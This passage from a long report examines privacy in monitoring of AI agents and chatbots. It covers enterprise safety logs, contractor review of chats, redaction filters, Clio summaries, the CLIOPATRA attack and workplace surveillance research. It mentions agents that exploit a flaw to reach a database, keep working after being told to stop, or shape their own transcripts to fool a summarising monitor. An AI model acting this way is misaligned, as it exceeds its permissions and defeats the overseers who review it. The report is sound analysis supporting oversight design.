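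Engineers can reduce the need for that trust. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Remote attestation makes the processor produce a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so a customer can check it against a version that outsiders have inspected. Tetali argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, though software updates remain a problem, presumably because each update produces a new program to check. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Until one does, customers have to rely mainly on the companies' word that staff can't see content.

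Even so, Anthropic's staff can probably see much less than they could in June. If a customer has adopted the whole system, a curious or careless reviewer at Anthropic can no longer open that customer's sessions, and anyone who breaks into Anthropic won't find the transcripts there.

### The employer as reviewer

Customers now have to check the alerts themselves. Help Net Security told security managers, "The alert queue is now yours to staff." Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and, according to Metz, expects the storage fees that customers pay their cloud providers to be "immaterial". Staff time is likely to cost more. Anthropic says it still helps to have a person confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and it gave no false positive rate when it announced the system. A provider's reviewers get practice in telling real misuse from false positives because they see alerts from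 thousands of customers, while a security analyst at an insurance company may see a few a month, between other duties, and have to learn each time what a normal agent session looks like.

Anthropic reports that many customers asked for the reviewer to be one of their own people, already trained and cleared for the material. This is an improvement for the customers' clients. In the billing case, the subscriber told the subscription company about losing their job, and under the new system that information stays with the company and its cloud supplier.

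A change that protects the company's secrets from its supplier can leave its employees more exposed to the company. Under the June rule, a stranger at Anthropic might have read that the engineer had lost two days to the fault and was anxious about her performance review, but that stranger had no influence over her pay. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the person who investigates works for her employer. The same applies to her colleague in hospital, whose prospects depend on what people at his own company know.

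How much more exposed employees are depends on what the security team can open, and accounts differ. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame reports that the encrypted records, which can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Both may be true if the team takes the identifier from the Safety Case and looks up the session in the company's separate logs. OpenAI similarly says that customers can investigate alerts with information in their own systems. In that case, the protected format safeguards employees by stopping managers from browsing the safety store. But it also gives companies that kept no logs a reason to start, since a security team can do little with an alert if it can't see what happened.

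Many employers could already read their staff's work on company systems. The new alerts give them a reason to look at a particular session and a place to record the result. Safety Cases can feed into the software that security teams use to gather warnings from across the company's computers. An alert about an agent would appear there alongside warnings about odd logins and large downloads, which are often about people. Anthropic says that its customers have long monitored for insider risk and now want help doing the same for agents. Neither company's announcement limits what an employer may do with an alert about a member of staff, so any limits have to come from the employer's own policy or from labour and data protection law.

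The monitoring systems look for both misbehaving users and misbehaving agents, and it would help employees if alerts distinguished between them. Anthropic gives high priority to stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Its public example is an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. A Safety Case about database access could therefore involve an attacker with a stolen password, an engineer who broke the rules or an agent that went too far, and the engineer is under suspicion until the analyst has read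 the session.

### Courts and intruders

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, the court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to Dataconomy, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it "a sweeping and unnecessary demand". The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The people who wrote those chats were not parties to the case and had no part in the alleged copying.

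The preservation order did not affect customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. This protection is the strongest practical argument for the older form of ZDR, and the 30-day rule removed it. Anthropic's exception for data that it is "legally required to keep" would apply to a similar order, so Anthropic could have to keep data for a year or more instead of 30 days.

Moving the log to the customer changes which lawsuits could force its disclosure. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could demand logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI provider. Suits against the customer are probably the more common danger. An employee claiming unfair dismissal, or a client claiming that a bank mishandled an account, could ask for the relevant sessions, and so could the employer's own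 lawyers when preparing a defence. The protected format might make these requests harder to meet, but the company's ordinary logs would have no such protection.

Stored transcripts can also be stolen. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The attacker took some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or responses. The incident is weak evidence about the safety of stored prompts, since Mixpanel didn't hold any, but it shows that customers' data can be stolen from an AI company's suppliers, which the customers didn't choose.

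Under the new systems, a thief who wants everyone's transcripts has to break into each customer separately. But some customers will protect their transcripts less well than Anthropic would have, and a transcript can contain passwords that are worth more to a thief than the conversation itself. The engineer's transcript, for example, includes the database password that the agent found in a configuration file. Anyone who steals a readable copy before the company changes that password could use it to open the live billing records of every subscriber, including those whose accounts the agent never touched.

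## Human reading of conversations and the filters meant to protect users

Banks and law firms can now keep their transcripts in storage they control. People on consumer plans can't, so their privacy depends largely on what the AI company removes from a conversation before someone reads it. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published a rare account of how OpenAI does this.

### Project Lily

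OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drawing on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors review the quality of replies rather than look for rogue agents or abusive users. They summarise what a user wanted and rate several versions of ChatGPT's reply from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. OpenAI wants replies with less flattery, fewer emojis and no claims to human experience.

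The contractors can see whole conversations, but no usernames. Above the prompt, they also see a "user memories summary", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). In many of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret.

The summary makes the user easier to identify, even with the username removed. Thousands of people might ask about a rare illness, but perhaps only one of them teaches music in a particular town. OpenAI probably includes the summary because ChatGPT uses remembered details in its answers, and a reviewer can't judge the answers without them. Wherever people review transcripts, the context that makes their reviews accurate also helps to identify the person.

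Before a conversation reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, an AI model that masks names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. A better filter could catch more uncommon identifiers, but it would help less with personal content, because an account of a divorce can identify the couple to anyone who knows them, even without names.

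404 Media also asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. The company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but its website mostly discusses human review in relation to safety and rule-breaking. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor reading them. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected the chats.

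The investigation is strong evidence that contractors read personal material, since 404 Media saw real prompts and OpenAI admitted that some details get through. The leaked prompts aren't a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Meta's contractors may also see certain personal information when they work on projects to personalise its AI, the company told Fortune (2025).

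OpenAI's contractors are also strangers to almost everyone whose chats they read. When a company reviews its own engineers' sessions, the reviewer may know the engineer and the colleagues she mentions, so removing names protects them much less.

### When companies may read consumer chats

Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* summarises the companies' published rules. The table combines those rules with Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content.

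| | Reading to improve the AI | Reading for safety | How long chats are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Allowed unless the user opts out | Still possible after an opt-out, and for Temporary Chats | Deleted chats normally go within 30 days, but de-identified copies and data needed for legal or security reasons can stay |
| Google (Gemini) | Allowed for some saved chats, which Google disconnects from the account | Still possible if the user turns off saved activity | Up to three years for chats a person has reviewed; up to 72 hours for new chats with saved activity off |
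| Anthropic (Claude) | Allowed if the user's settings permit it, after Anthropic separates the chat from account details | Possible for chats that safety systems flag | Generally 30 days for Incognito Chats; up to two years for flagged content |

All three companies let users opt out of review for product improvement, but not of review for safety. Microsoft says Copilot users can't opt out completely because it needs some human review to investigate suspected violations. Control monitoring would fall under this safety exception.

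The right to refuse also depends on the default. OpenAI's setting is on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, and switching it off doesn't exclude earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats for improvement only if users have switched the setting on, but Tom's Hardware wrote that such settings are on by default in every chatbot it could think of. It is therefore unclear how many Claude users deliberately chose to allow this.

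Google can keep a conversation for up to three years once a reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes their activity, so the user can't withdraw it. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but its exception for de-identified copies can have a similar effect. How much that matters depends on how well OpenAI removed the identifying details.

### How much redaction misses

Redaction replaces identifying details with labels such as "private person" or "account number", leaving the rest of the text readable. OpenAI has released a version of Privacy Filter that anyone can download, so outsiders can test it. The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

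All rows of the table except the last give OpenAI's own results, from *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), which tested the model independently on 32 datasets.

| Text | Personal details missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six European languages | 2% |
| Passwords and access keys in program code | 3.5% |
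| Synthetic legal and medical questions | 20.5% |
| Details on their own, with nothing to show what they are | 42% |
| Addresses on their own | 79% |
| English financial text | 51% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Uppala counted a detail as caught only if the filter marked its exact beginning and end. But they show that the filter does well on text that resembles its training data and much worse on short fragments and specialised documents, so a single headline figure can mislead. Agent logs contain many such fragments, such as a line from a database without a surrounding sentence.

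Small miss rates also add up over a transcript. If a transcript contains ten personal details and the filter misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

at the 2 per cent rate, and 1 − 0.795¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent at the rate for legal and medical questions. In practice the misses aren't independent. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so the same people may go unprotected in one transcript after another.

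Results for other languages conflict. Uppala found that the filter recognised almost no personal names in Persian and Ukrainian text, while OpenAI reported that the filter caught 86 per cent of personal details in Arabic and 89 per cent in Russian. Part of the gap is probably because Uppala tested the filter on encyclopaedic text, which mentions many public figures, and OpenAI designed it to leave public information alone.

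These figures are for the public version of the filter. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which could perform much better. After further training on a tenth of the available legal and medical examples, the filter missed 4 per cent of details in that test, down from 20.5 per cent. A company that uses AI control measures could also train a filter on its own logs, but someone would first have to read and label enough of them.

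A filter can also remove too much. In program code, about a quarter of what Privacy Filter marked as a secret wasn't one. Such mistakes matter less to a contractor rating the tone of a reply than to a reviewer who needs to know exactly which file an agent opened. Hsu and Berlin (2026) write in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that current detectors still fall short on coverage and precision. They set their own detector's thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations to keep false detections low in realistic use.

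Their detector looks for 12 kinds of identifier, including passport, bank account and patient numbers. Even a perfect version would not remove the fact that somebody is in hospital. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a therapist nearby. Redaction can hide the user's age and town, but the request still reveals the illness. In the paper's experiment, software that guesses people's interests for advertising still assigned an average of 1.93 labels to each prompt after redaction.

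### Summaries in place of transcripts

A company can avoid this problem by not showing reviewers any conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that reports how people use Claude without anyone reading their chats. The motives included protecting privacy and sparing reviewers work that is repetitive and can expose them to distressing material.

In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask Claude to run tabletop role-playing games, but not what any one player wrote.

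In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right broad topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. When Anthropic audited the output from 5,000 real conversations, it found no groups with private data. Both results support using Clio to study general patterns, but they don't show whether a summary would include a detail that makes an agent's action harmless.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers use its results. In a 2026 pilot, Stanford and Oxford each studied results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR studied results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic's staff read every group description first and removed or redacted between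 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of them.

Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to require more users per group. The weakness would matter more inside a single company, where a phrase from an internal tool could point to the five people who work on it.

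Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success with a deliberate attack, described in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus synthetic medical conversations that served as targets. They then planted other chats designed to make Clio's summaries reveal a target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the illness in 39 per cent of cases when Clio used Claude models, compared with 22 per cent when guessing from those facts alone. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attack worked on only 2 per cent of targets, but every answer it gave was correct.

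Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know a study's dates in advance and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a very large number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that the Imperial audit didn't adequately rule out the attack. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for published research on ordinary users, but it does little for the few people who remain exposed.

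In AI control, the agent under suspicion writes much of its own transcript, so it wouldn't have to plant chats or get past random sampling to influence a summary of its work. The CLIOPATRA experiment showed that text inside a conversation can manipulate the model that summarises it, though the experiment tested leaks of private information rather than concealment by an agent. A reviewer who sees only the summary might miss an attack that would be obvious in the list of commands.

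Simple precautions help against accidental leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Summaries that quoted users leaked these strings in 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained any. After Mehta masked identifiers and withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations, no strings leaked. But this was an easy test for the masking, because the masking searched for the same formats that Mehta had planted.

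*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger protection, differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the likely results, so nobody can learn much about any single record from them. Google used the method to study what people ask its image generator to make. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports minimal leakage under an attack designed to detect whether particular conversations were in the data.

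The same guarantee makes the method unsuitable for finding a single rogue session. If 10 sessions in a million are harmful, a control team needs to see those 10, but differential privacy limits how much any one of them can affect the results. A minimum group size can hide them too, since 10 sessions would fall below Mehta's threshold of 25. Group summaries are more useful for finding coordinated misuse or faults that recur across hundreds of sessions. For example, Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, because the evidence was in the pattern across accounts.

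### The billing alert behind a filter

A reviewer therefore still needs information about one session to decide whether an alert is real, though the company can mask or condense that session first. In the billing case, the reviewer had to learn that the engineer's team kept the database password in the configuration file for such work. He might have learned this from a comment in the file.

| In the transcript | Would a filter for identifiers mask it? | Does the reviewer need it? |
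|---|---|---|
| The customer's name and address | Usually the name, less reliably the address | No |
| The customer's lost job | No | No |
| The colleague's hospital tests | No | No |
| The database password | Usually | No, but he needs to know what it opens |
| The engineer's request | Only names and similar details | Yes |
| The agent's commands | Not deliberately, but it may mask harmless codes | Yes |
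| The comment about the password | No, unless it mistakes part of it for a secret | Yes |

Masking the customer's name helps, but it leaves in the job loss and the hospital tests, which are probably the most sensitive facts in the transcript. The colleague gets very little protection, because the reviewer can guess who wrote the billing code and is away this week.

The company could set a stronger filter to remove anything about health or money. That would hide the hospital tests, but it would also hide the double payment, which was the agent's reason for opening the customer's record. Without it, the reviewer would see an agent take a password and look up a stranger for no apparent reason. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that in sensitive settings, too much redaction can remove context that people need for review and auditing.

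The company also cannot decide in advance which facts are irrelevant. If the agent had sent the support desk's note about the lost job to a debt collector, that note would be the main evidence of harm. A filter that always removed such notes would protect the customer's privacy from the reviewer, but it would also make it harder to discover that the agent had shared the customer's information with someone else.

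A summary of the single session could work better. It could say, "While tracing double payments, the agent took a password from a configuration file and looked up one customer." This leaves out the hospital tests and the job loss, but may be enough to close the alert if the reviewer already knows the team's practice. Anthropic already monitors its own staff partly in this way.

A summary could also describe the same events as "The agent searched for credentials and accessed customer data without permission". Anthropic warns researchers that the descriptions in Anthropic Insights sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. A legal explanation, for instance, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". If summaries of alerts had the same bias, reviewers would open more transcripts than necessary and might already suspect the engineer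 when they start reading.

A sensible compromise is for reviewers to start with a summary, move to a masked transcript if that isn't enough, and uncover individual passages only after recording a reason. The tests of Privacy Filter and Clio didn't measure how often a reviewer would reach the right verdict at each step. A company could find out by giving some reviewers the masked version of old alerts and others the full version, then comparing their decisions.

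The extra steps would add about eight hours a week to the original 42 if reviewers spent two more minutes on half of the 500 weekly alerts that remained after filtering in the earlier example. But the billing reviewer could uncover the comment about the password without opening the discussion thread, and information about the colleague's hospital tests would stay within his team.

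## Studies of electronic monitoring at work

Even a masked transcript shows a reviewer what the engineer asked the agent to do. Psychologists have studied people in roughly her position since the 1980s, in research on electronic performance monitoring, which means recording employees' work by technical means. In nearly all of these studies the employer was checking the employee, whereas in AI control the company is checking the software she uses. The studies therefore measured how monitoring affects the people it targets, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to someone who merely appears in the log.

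### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses of electronic monitoring, which pool the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, appeared in 2022. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress whatever form it takes.

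*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 samples. It expressed each result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means two things are unrelated.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
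| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Rule-breaking here includes working more slowly than agreed, wasting the company's resources and humiliating colleagues, as reported by the employees or their co-workers. The two teams presumably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

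The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. This is plausible, since participants in one of them were undergraduates who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and had no job to lose. But most field studies compared monitored and unmonitored staff without random assignment, and many took place in call centres, so the correlation may arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely. There is good evidence that monitored workers are more stressed, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the stress.

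### What a correlation of 0.1 means

A correlation of 0.1 between monitoring and stress means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people, because the share accounted for is the square of the correlation (0.1² = 0.01).

Suppose a company monitors a random half of its 1,000 employees, and the correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is entirely causal. If stress follows a bell curve, about 272 of the 500 monitored employees would be in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with 228 of the 500 unmonitored employees. If monitoring had no effect, the figure would be about 250 for each group. Hardly anyone could tell from their own experience that monitoring had made a difference, but it would affect many people across a large industry.

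The effect on stress also varies widely around the average. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies, which implies that it falls between −0.24 and 0.46 in most settings. In about a quarter of settings, monitored staff would be less stressed than unmonitored staff. At the upper end of the range, the increase in stress would be serious. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any one company, and it matters more which kinds of monitoring AI control resembles.

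### Cheating under surveillance

Employers often monitor staff to stop them breaking rules, yet monitoring has a small positive correlation with rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) summarises two studies that try to explain this. In the first, a survey of more than 100 US employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The reason could simply be that employers monitor the staff they already distrust.

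The researchers then ran an experiment in which another 200 employees completed a series of tasks, and told half of them that they were working under electronic surveillance. Everyone later had an opportunity to cheat, and those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. People who think catching misconduct is someone else's job may stop checking their own conduct.

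The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but it is small. With 100 people in each group, a study can reliably detect an effect only if it is about twice as large as the average in the meta-analysis, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offence, such as theft by restaurant workers, when punishment follows quickly.

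There is also evidence that monitoring can improve work. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya. When the monitor's activity was made more visible, with no change to pay or technology, the workers did better on parts of the task they were not directly paid for. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality was higher when assessments were closer together. However, in *Is it that You Can't Learn, or You Won't Learn?*, Lu, Bellos and colleagues (2022) warned that monitoring sales staff can disrupt routines that already work well. Skilled engineers have many such routines.

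If a weaker sense of responsibility carries over to AI control, engineers who know that a monitor reads every command may check their agents' commands less carefully. That would harm safety as well as the engineers, since companies also rely on staff to report odd behaviour. However, Thiel and colleagues tested responsibility for people's own conduct, and responsibility for software may not work the same way.

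### Purpose, notice and scope

The clearest differences that Siegel and colleagues found involve feedback and performance targets. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback and −0.10 when it didn't. Its correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without. Performance targets made a similar difference to satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.25 when workers had to meet a target and −0.08 when they didn't.

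A worker who sees her score all day is constantly reminded that someone is keeping it, which may explain why feedback makes things worse. A control monitor normally gives engineers no score or target, and this is the best reason in the data to expect a mild effect from AI control. It isn't conclusive, because the estimates without feedback are imprecise, and Ravid and colleagues found added stress regardless of how the employer monitored.

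The effect of explaining why staff are monitored is less certain than advice to employers often implies. Siegel and colleagues had too few studies to compare how monitoring meant to help staff develop and monitoring meant to serve the organisation affect stress or satisfaction. Satisfaction suffered somewhat more when employers gave no reason than when they said they were checking performance (−0.17 against −0.09). The opposite was true for stress, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

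Employees seem to view monitoring more favourably when employers are open about it. In an earlier version of their work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 per cent. However, employees who accept monitoring can still find it stressful.

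Thiel told Cowboy State Daily, in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), that most people in his research had reacted negatively to monitoring, particularly when employers used it to punish. In the experiment, monitored participants cheated less if they felt fairly treated. The researchers created that feeling by having the administrator speak respectfully and by paying the promised cash reward, neither of which had much to do with the surveillance itself. A company that treats its engineers badly in other ways may therefore gain little from a well-written monitoring notice.

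Narrow scope is the hardest of these remedies to combine with AI control. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of monitoring aimed at malicious staff, recommends that employers collect only what they need to address risks they can document, and calls for research on reducing the volume of logs. A control team, however, wants complete transcripts, which also resemble one of the more disliked kinds of record. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, including the recording of chats and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker attachment to the employer. If a company can't collect less, it can still limit who opens the log and what they may do with it.

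### Employers that count their staff's use of AI

By 2026 some employers were already tracking how much each employee used AI, for reasons unrelated to safety. JPMorgan, Meta and KPMG set up internal dashboards for this, according to *How Meta and Others Track AI Use, and Why It's Getting Complicated* (2026), and some employers used the figures to compare workers and inform decisions about performance. AI use is usually measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

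Employees responded by using more tokens than their work required, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Fortune mentions a report that Amazon staff did this to meet the company's AI metrics. Amazon closed an employee-made leaderboard in late May. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer, in *The Pulse*, that they also inflated their usage, because they feared appearing to use too little rather than to climb the rankings. DORA, a research programme on software development, sees some benefit in tracking because it can encourage hesitant developers to try AI tools.

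These are anecdotes, and a token count reveals far less than a transcript. But they show that engineers will change how they work with AI when they think someone is judging them on it. This also makes control harder, because sessions run only to raise someone's score add to the false alerts.

Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people who used ChatGPT in their jobs. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, especially where the employer had no policy on generative AI. The study measured general concern about privacy and didn't test the effect of an employer's log, but it suggests one way control monitoring could backfire. An engineer who dislikes the log might keep awkward questions out of the company's tool and put them to a chatbot on her own phone, where the company can't monitor them.

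### Target or bystander

In AI control, the monitor officially checks the agent for faults and observes the engineer only incidentally. An engineer who believes this has less reason to feel distrusted than a call-centre worker whose manager grades every call. She may even welcome the monitor, since it could show that the agent deleted a database and she did not.

But the same transcript also shows which basic questions the engineer asked, which of the agent's mistakes she missed, and whether she delegated a task because it was tedious or because she didn't know how to do it. Before coding agents, much of this left no record. An engineer could look something up in a book, try three bad ideas and show her colleagues only the fourth. A manager could learn these things from the log even though the engineer is officially a bystander, so the log's effect on her probably depends on whether she trusts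 the company to keep managers from reading it.

Meta also monitored staff without officially evaluating them, though the purpose of its programme was to train AI and not to control it. In April 2026 the company began installing software on US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. The recordings were meant to teach AI agents how people use computers. Meta said that it wouldn't use them in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, and told Fortune that it wouldn't use them for any purpose other than training AI.

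More than 1,800 employees still signed a petition against the programme, NDTV reported in *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, but the protesters considered this inadequate. Later that month an engineer discovered that the data was accessible across the company. The affected tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to documents seen by WIRED (*Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*). A senior executive had earlier described the data as "tightly controlled". Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it, but suspended the programme within hours. By mid-September the programme had not resumed, and the company said it would be optional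 if it did.

The protest shows that a promise not to evaluate people doesn't by itself reassure them, but it doesn't show how staff would react to control monitoring. Meta's employees feared that they were training their replacements, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* notes that the company cut 8,000 jobs in May. Many engineers would support the purpose of a log that exists to catch dangerous AI. The security lapse is more relevant, because the same kind of mistake with a control log could let an engineer's manager see her sessions, even if nobody had decided to use them against her.

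### From safety log to personnel file

No employer is publicly known to have disciplined an employee or lowered her performance rating because of a log kept for AI control. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such logs are new, disciplinary files are rarely public, and an employee may never learn what shaped her manager's opinion of her.

In the nearest documented case, colleagues at a Dutch recruitment firm found ChatGPT conversations on the work laptop of a consultant who was on sick leave in June 2025. He had asked how large a severance payment to seek. Ten days later the firm dismissed him on seven grounds, including concerns about his integrity based on the chats. In May 2026 a court ruled the immediate dismissal unjustified and awarded him about £6,500, according to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats*. The firm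 found the chats by accident, whereas a control reviewer comes across such material as a normal part of the job.

Lawyers are also advising employers to look at AI logs. *Managing AI Risk In The Workplace* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a hypothetical case in which an employee's prompts to the employer's own AI tool are the first sign of a plan to start a rival business. A company practising AI control would know where to find such prompts, which the firm calls a valuable source of evidence for employers who know where to look.

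Security monitoring may already have spread into staff assessment. Emily Hartstone, who runs an AI governance company, says in TechTarget's *Ethical AI surveillance balances oversight and transparency* that many companies justify new AI monitoring with policies written years earlier. A company might, for example, cite a policy on securing its devices to justify using behavioural scores in performance reviews. Hartstone names no company and sells safeguards against this sort of problem, so her account is more a plausible warning than a documented case.

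Some reuse of monitoring logs would be hard to object to. If a transcript shows an engineer telling an agent to disable a safeguard and hide the change, few people would expect the company to ignore that because the log was meant for monitoring the AI. Using the log to decide who is slow or who asks too many simple questions is easier to object to, and it would give a distorted picture because monitors flag some kinds of engineering work much more often than others. A company could allow the first use and forbid the second. The rule would be more credible if managers had no access to the log and the security team had to record each time it passed something on.

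### An experiment on the same log

Researchers could test directly whether monitoring affects people less when they are bystanders. They would give all participants the same coding agent. For two groups, they would keep the same kind of transcripts, telling one group that reviewers use them to check the AI and the other that reviewers use them to check the participants. A third group would work without a log. To avoid lying, the researchers could send the first group's transcripts to a reviewer who assesses only the agent, and the second group's to one who assesses the programmers.

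The work should last for weeks and resemble a real job, because little stress shows up in short laboratory studies. Besides asking participants about stress and trust, the researchers could count how often participants asked the agent basic questions and how often they switched to an unlogged tool. The researchers could also plant an error in the agent's work to see who noticed it. If participants in the AI-checked group missed the error more often than those without a log, the result would support the idea that monitoring an agent makes its user feel less responsible for it.

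The study would have to be large. The usual rule of thumb for the number of people per group is

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the difference between two groups divided by the normal spread of scores. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so detecting an average monitoring effect takes around 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all. If being a bystander only halves the effect, the difference between the two logged groups is about 0.1, and each would need 1,600 people. A single AI company might struggle to find that many willing engineers, but several companies could pool theirs, or researchers could hire freelance programmers.

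The researchers could also give half of each logged group a binding promise that nobody with influence over their pay or future work will see the transcripts. If the promise made little difference to people whose agent was under review, they probably either saw themselves as bystanders already or didn't believe the promise. The researchers could tell which by asking them at the end who they thought had read their sessions.

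## Experiments on attention, rare events and repeated alerts

Nearly everything a control reviewer opens is harmless, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. The reviewer may dismiss the one alert that matters, which is a safety problem. The reviewer also bears the boredom and effort of the work, and the blame if a real case gets through. Some remedies reduce one of these problems but make the other worse.

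### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory test that imitated the radar screen. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

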